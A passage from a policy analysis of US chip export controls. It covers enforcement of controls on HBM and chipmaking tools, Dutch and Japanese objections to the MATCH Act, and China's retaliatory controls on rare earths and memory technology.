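Other changes make the period since 2022 hard to interpret. China's third national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest. Beijing's 50% rule for domestic equipment took effect in late 2025. A worldwide shortage of chipmaking tools has also pushed some Chinese fabs towards local suppliers, according to 이.

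Supporters of tool controls can accept that the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking. If China would have pursued self-reliance anyway, the controls may bring it forward by only a few years while reducing chip output in the meantime. That tradeoff looks better to someone who thinks the next few years of AI development matter most than to someone who expects a long competition in which Washington will want to keep its leverage.

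Partial controls with long notice may encourage self-reliance without slowing production much. Schneider compares gradual controls to removing puzzle pieces one at a time. If China loses access to one foreign etching machine, a fab can test a Chinese replacement on a line where every other tool is foreign and reliable. If it lost many tools at once, engineers would find it much harder to keep the line running or to identify which new machine was causing defects.

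### Evidence that would separate the two claims

The most useful data would be each fab's purchases by type of tool, starting before the United States restricted Huawei in 2019. Researchers could then compare YMTC, which is on the Entity List, with CXMT, which is not. If both companies moved to Chinese tools at the same pace, Beijing's policies would probably explain most of the change. If YMTC moved much faster, the controls probably contributed. The comparison should stop at the end of 2025, because Beijing's 50% rule now pushes both companies toward Chinese tools.

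BIS loosened controls on seven kinds of tool in December 2024, which provides another test. If fabs that could buy the foreign versions again went back to them, Chinese toolmakers had probably depended on protection from foreign competition. If the fabs kept buying Chinese machines, the controls may have helped create toolmakers that can now compete without that protection.

To measure how much output a fab loses by switching to Chinese tools, researchers would need to compare yields and production speeds on similar lines, some with foreign tools and others with Chinese ones. For lithography, the number of sellable chips that SMIC or CXMT makes on Aishengna's machines in 2027 would be more informative than the number of machines delivered. If a servicing ban takes effect, the overlay and working hours of ASML's machines in China over the following 18 months would show whether local engineers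 and substitute parts can keep the machines running well.

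## Whether wider controls can be enforced, and how other governments respond

As controls move upstream from the finished AI chip, officials have to watch more goods, and more of the sellers are outside the United States. BIS can follow a handful of chip designers fairly closely, but to police tool parts it would have to follow thousands of suppliers, many of them German or Japanese. To stop the servicing of ASML's machines in China, it would need either the Dutch government's help or a credible threat against ASML.

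### What officials would have to watch

| | Size and value | Sellers | What officials can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | About $31,000 for an H100 in 2025; an eight-chip server weighs over 100 kilograms | A few designers, but many server makers and resellers | Serial numbers, large data centres and, for some newer chips, the country they are in |
| HBM stacks | About a fifth of a gram; roughly $4,000 in Shenzhen | Three main manufacturers with few direct buyers | Sales up to the packaging plant, and very little afterwards |
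| Tool parts | From cheap seals to large lasers | Thousands, including makers of unauthorised copies | Specialised parts such as light sources, but not pumps or valves |
| Servicing | Nothing physical, and some of it happens remotely | A few toolmakers and many local subcontractors | Toolmakers' own records, but not the work of independent engineers |

HBM is especially hard to police at a border because it is so small. A thousand of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips contain 4,000 stacks, which together would weigh less than a kilogram and sell for about $16 million in Shenzhen. Customs officers have little chance of finding them, so the best place to enforce the control is the first sale. AI chips are also valuable for their size, but the data centres that use them are easier to find.

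Controls on tool parts look enforceable only for a short list of specialised items, such as light sources for lithography machines. A control on ordinary valves would require officials to judge thousands of industrial sales, nearly all of them harmless.

Regulators could easily check whether ASML and Tokyo Electron were complying with a servicing ban, because both companies keep records of their engineers' visits and have a lot to lose by lying. Checking on a Chinese subcontractor who used to work for them would be almost impossible.

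### Diverted HBM

The Taiwanese cases of late 2024 and early 2025, in which companies attached HBM to simple processors, seemed to have ended when those companies' revenues returned to normal. The method has since reappeared, and The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reports that it has begun to catch on among smugglers. According to Stan, the report says that packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak for any data centre. Workshops in China then remove the memory, damaging many of the stacks.

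No one has published a reliable figure for the quantity of smuggled HBM. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* criticised the report for relying on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is 80,000 Huawei chips with memory smuggled in 2026. At four stacks per chip, that would be about 320,000 stacks before packaging losses, or about 2.5% of the 13 million stacks China stockpiled before the controls.

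The Shenzhen price also suggests that the control still restricts supply. If smuggling were easy, more sellers would enter the trade and the price would fall towards the world price. But a high price makes smuggling worthwhile even when many stacks are lost. If a smuggler pays $1,000 for a stack and half the stacks survive removal, each usable stack costs $2,000, plus packaging and transport, and sells for $4,000.

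Stan mentions no official action in the 2026 cases, and the gap in the rules still appears to be open. Under the December 2024 rule, a package's classification depends on its processor if processing is its main function. BIS could argue that processing is not the main function of a package whose processor no one would buy, and so apply the HBM control without changing the rule. Controlling any package with a lot of HBM and very little computing power would be clearer, but BIS would then need exceptions for legitimate products, such as some networking chips.

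### Budget, staff and informants

BIS has little money for this work. Grunewald and Akula support a 60% increase in its budget, to $303 million, which implies an earlier budget of about $190 million, not much more than the price of one EUV machine. In 2024 BIS had fewer than 600 employees, who handled all kinds of controlled exports, not just chips.

CSIS reports "massive staff departures" from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), including experts who had negotiated earlier agreements with allies. BIS has also restricted travel to meetings of the Wassenaar Arrangement and reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments. These losses are particularly damaging for controls on chipmaking tools, because US officials have to agree with Dutch and Japanese officials on which machines to restrict.

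Fines deter only sellers who expect BIS to catch them. For a large illegal sale, the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction. If a seller keeps half the price as profit, the fine outweighs the gain only when:

chance of paying the fine × 2 > 0.5

The seller would have to expect a greater than one-in-four chance of paying the maximum. Prison sentences and the loss of access to American technology add to the deterrent for a large company, but much less for a broker whom US officials cannot reach.

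The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would raise the chance of detection by paying informants 10–30% of the fines their information leads to. An informant in a case like Bosch's, with a fine of about $36 million, would receive between $3.6 million and $10.8 million. Rewards could work well for HBM, because employees at a packaging plant may notice an order that makes no commercial sense. But the money has to come from a fine that BIS can collect, so employees of established companies would have more reason to come forward than employees of shell companies.

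Warnings to memory makers and packagers would cost much less, and a company that has received a specific warning would find it harder to claim ignorance. EconoTimes' *Yonsei professor says Nvidia case exposes US export control gap* (2026) reports, citing Seoul professor Bong Young-shik rather than an official, that US officials are considering a stricter approach modelled on banking law, which would make chip companies responsible for illegal exports. Checking customers under such a rule seems practical for three HBM makers, but would be a heavy burden for thousands of small parts suppliers.

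### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government was openly opposing the MATCH Act by November 2026. It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far". If Congress adopted it, he said, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan (2026), *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

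*Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that Sjoerdsma mainly wanted the act removed from the defence bill. He planned to seek support from other EU trade ministers the following Monday. On 27 November, ten Dutch lawmakers submitted a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the act's extraterritorial provisions.

The act went into the bill despite the lobbying. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it. Sjoerdsma flew to Washington on 9 December, the day after the text came out, for two days of talks.

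Part of the Dutch objection to the Match Act is about sovereignty. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," Sjoerdsma said (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). In June, the country had joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip supply chains, partly to show Congress that it was a reliable partner without further restrictions on ASML.

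IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That is close to all of ASML's 2025 revenue from China, so it is best read as a worst case. Darroch reports that JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. According to Stan, ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the restrictions could backfire and provoke China.

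### Japanese and Korean interests

Japan's toolmakers depend on China even more than ASML does, and Beijing was already pressuring Japan in 2026. On 24 February China barred exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 more on a watch list, according to the lawyers 蒋 and 熊 (2026) in *中国出口管制快讯*. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for research on trade controls, records another 40 listings on 29 June, 20 on each list.

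Beijing's stated reason was Japan's military strength, not chips. But the rules also bar foreign companies from passing Chinese-made dual-use goods to the 40 organisations under the full ban, so China now makes its own extraterritorial claims. Tokyo has good reason to expect stricter chip controls to bring more listings.

South Korea could both gain and lose from the MATCH Act. Limits on CXMT would protect Samsung and SK Hynix from a growing competitor, and the act exempts their existing plants in China. Stricter rules for Japan would also help Korean toolmakers, which already need US licences for some sales that Japanese companies can make without them.

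Samsung and SK Hynix need permission from both the US and China to equip their plants in China, which makes them easy targets for retaliation. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that the US needs South Korea's cooperation. The argument is strong for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because American AI chips depend on Korean memory and US officials would need Korean investigators to trace diverted HBM.

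### The American reply

Supporters of the MATCH Act answer that Washington has already tried persuasion. ChinaTalk traces negotiations with the Netherlands and Japan back at least to the Biden administration. Yet ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service advanced Chinese fabs, while US rules forbid American toolmakers from doing so. Supporters consider this both unfair and dangerous.

ChinaTalk says that servicing tools in China provides up to 25% of a company's revenue. That cannot be right for ASML, because China accounted for 27% of its 2025 revenue from machines and services combined. Still, the complaint about servicing is justified.

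It is less convincing about sales of new machines. The Netherlands introduced its own controls in 2023 and has tightened them several times since, so negotiation has produced some agreement, though slowly. CSIS also doubts that Japan and the Netherlands could change their laws quickly. Even a government that wants to cooperate may need more than 150 days if it has to pass new legislation.

ChinaTalk adds that both allies already accept some American jurisdiction, because they let Washington use the foreign direct product rule to stop banned tools from being diverted through other countries. But letting Washington help enforce rules the Netherlands has chosen is very different from letting it impose rules the Netherlands has rejected.

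### The pipeline dispute of 1982

ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act with President Reagan's attempt to control allied exports. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American technology under licence.

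European governments were furious. Britain and France ordered companies to fulfil their contracts. In September a court in The Hague ruled that Sensor, a Dutch company with an American owner, could not use the US ban as an excuse for failing to deliver. Washington punished several European companies, but Reagan lifted the sanctions in November and the pipeline went ahead.

Both measures claim authority over European goods because of the American technology behind them, and both can leave a company unable to obey two governments at once. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to honour its service contracts in China, ASML would have to break either Dutch or American law.

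According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act follows long negotiations and gives allies notice, whereas Reagan acted with little consultation. ChinaTalk also argues that European leaders considered Soviet gas vital to their energy security, while ASML's Chinese sales are mainly a commercial interest. The Dutch government disputes that the sales are mainly a commercial interest, and Sjoerdsma called opposing the bill a matter of national interest.

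ASML also depends more on the United States than the pipeline companies did. Its light sources come from Cymer in California, and no one could replace them quickly. Threatening to cut ASML off would therefore be powerful, but carrying out the threat would also deprive TSMC, Intel and Micron of new machines. Dutch officials know that Washington might hesitate for this reason.

Another difference is that Reagan could end his sanctions himself, while a president would need Congress to repeal the MATCH Act before its five-year expiry. The administration could still enforce it loosely, as Sjoerdsma hopes.

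### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China can withhold upstream inputs of its own. It produces about 98% of the world's primary gallium and most of its refined germanium, metals used in radio chips, fibre optics and infrared equipment. It also dominates refining of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and parts of chipmaking tools.

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. It banned exports of both metals to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS released its HBM controls. Germanium prices outside China roughly doubled between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, and gallium also became much more expensive. American AI chip production continued, because the processors are mostly silicon and buyers could find some of the metals elsewhere.

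Rare earths gave Beijing much more leverage. In April 2025 it responded to US tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earths and related magnets, and within two months shortages had interrupted production at some car plants. That July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in China to a deal on magnets.

A larger confrontation followed the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 29 September 2025. On 9 October, China's Ministry of Commerce required permission to export technology for mining and refining rare earths, making magnets, and maintaining the production lines (*公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定*, 2025). A weekly Shenzhen trade bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2025), lists this decision and the Affiliates Rule in the same issue, along with Chinese controls on rare-earth goods made abroad.

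China's controls on foreign-made goods closely resembled the US de minimis rule, but with a threshold of 0.1% instead of the usual 25%. A $10 million chipmaking machine could have needed a Chinese licence if it contained $10,000 of the listed rare-earth materials.

In November, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October measures. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025) also suspended, until 27 November 2026, the clause containing the ban on gallium and germanium. The sequence is good evidence that China's controls helped narrow the American ones. It does not show how much each concession was worth, because the truce also covered tariffs and other trade.

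Beijing could respond to the MATCH Act in the same way. In July it denounced the plan to add the chip bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, Chow reports. It had already issued regulations in April that combine its export controls and anti-sanctions powers in one framework. CSIS expects Beijing to use this framework against European as well as American companies.

Companies that comply with American export controls could also face legal trouble in China. In August 2026, China's Justice Ministry found that parts of an EU investigation of the retailer JD.com broke Chinese rules against improper foreign jurisdiction (深圳市商务发展促进中心, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*, 2026). China might apply similar reasoning to a toolmaker that stopped servicing SMIC because of an American law.

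ChinaTalk suggests that retaliation might be milder if Congress imposes the controls, because the president could tell Beijing that he has no power to remove them. But that lack of power would also make it harder to end a rare-earth shortage with the kind of bargain Washington and Beijing made in 2025.

### China's draft rule on memory technology

China is also considering controls on memory technology. Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) reproduces an official notice of 16 October 2026 that proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The notice invited comments until 15 November.

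The new restrictions are still a draft, but exporters must already register the listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry before transferring or licensing them abroad. This requirement took effect immediately and applies until the revised list comes into force. It also covers exports that had begun but were not complete by 16 October.

The memory provisions are in the section on AI chip design. Downing (2026), in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*, reports that they cover technology for NAND and DRAM but not finished chips or solid-state drives. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját* (2026) says a memory design would need a licence if it meets any of three conditions:

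- it uses wafer bonding, which joins circuits made on separate wafers
- it has an input and output speed of at least 1.5 gigabits a second
- it stores at least 8 gigabits per square millimetre

These thresholds may be unreliable, because the Hungarian site misdates the draft to 2024. The density figure is plausible for NAND but not for DRAM, since it is 40 times the 0.20 gigabits at which BIS considers DRAM advanced.

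The main concern for Samsung and SK Hynix is YMTC's patents. YMTC makes a NAND chip's memory cells and control circuits on separate wafers and then bonds them, and Samsung plans a similar design for its next generation of NAND, with more than 400 layers. Both Korean companies have reportedly discussed patent licences with YMTC. If Beijing refused or delayed permission for the licences, they might have to design around the patents or risk a lawsuit.

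The effect on AI chips would probably be small, because the Korean companies have little need for Chinese HBM designs. China's Commerce Ministry says the revision is not aimed at any country and promises almost immediate approval for some exports, such as those needed to have chips made abroad (谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The ministry's examples do not include patent licences for Korean competitors.

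### Which extensions need allied consent

The United States can claim legal authority over almost any advanced chipmaking tool, but it has the most practical power over sellers that are American or depend heavily on American supplies.

| Extension | What the United States can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits on American AI chips and rented computing | Write the rules and restrict the sellers | Access to foreign data centres for inspections |
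| Closing the gap for HBM on simple processors | Apply the HBM control to these packages | Korean and Taiwanese help in finding them |
| Adding CXMT to the Entity List | Cut off American tools and parts | Japanese and Dutch consent to stop most of their companies' sales |
| Older immersion DUV machines | Threaten ASML's and Nikon's access to American technology | Dutch and Japanese licence refusals |
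| Servicing by ASML and Tokyo Electron | Restrict American staff and parts | Dutch and Japanese servicing bans |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Restrict American parts | Matching German and Japanese controls |
| Photoresist for immersion DUV | Restrict the few American suppliers | Japanese controls |
| Ordinary DRAM | Restrict Micron, and claim authority over Korean memory | South Korean cooperation |

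Controls on finished chips and rented computing are therefore the easiest to extend without a dispute with allies. The defence bill would tighten those on rented computing by making the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, Shepardson and Freifeld report. The United States can also tighten its HBM rules, but it needs Korean and Taiwanese help to enforce them.

In practice, controls on older lithography machines, servicing and photoresist need allied consent. The MATCH Act would let the United States impose them without it, but a Dutch or Japanese government that rejected the rules would have little reason to help find companies that broke them.
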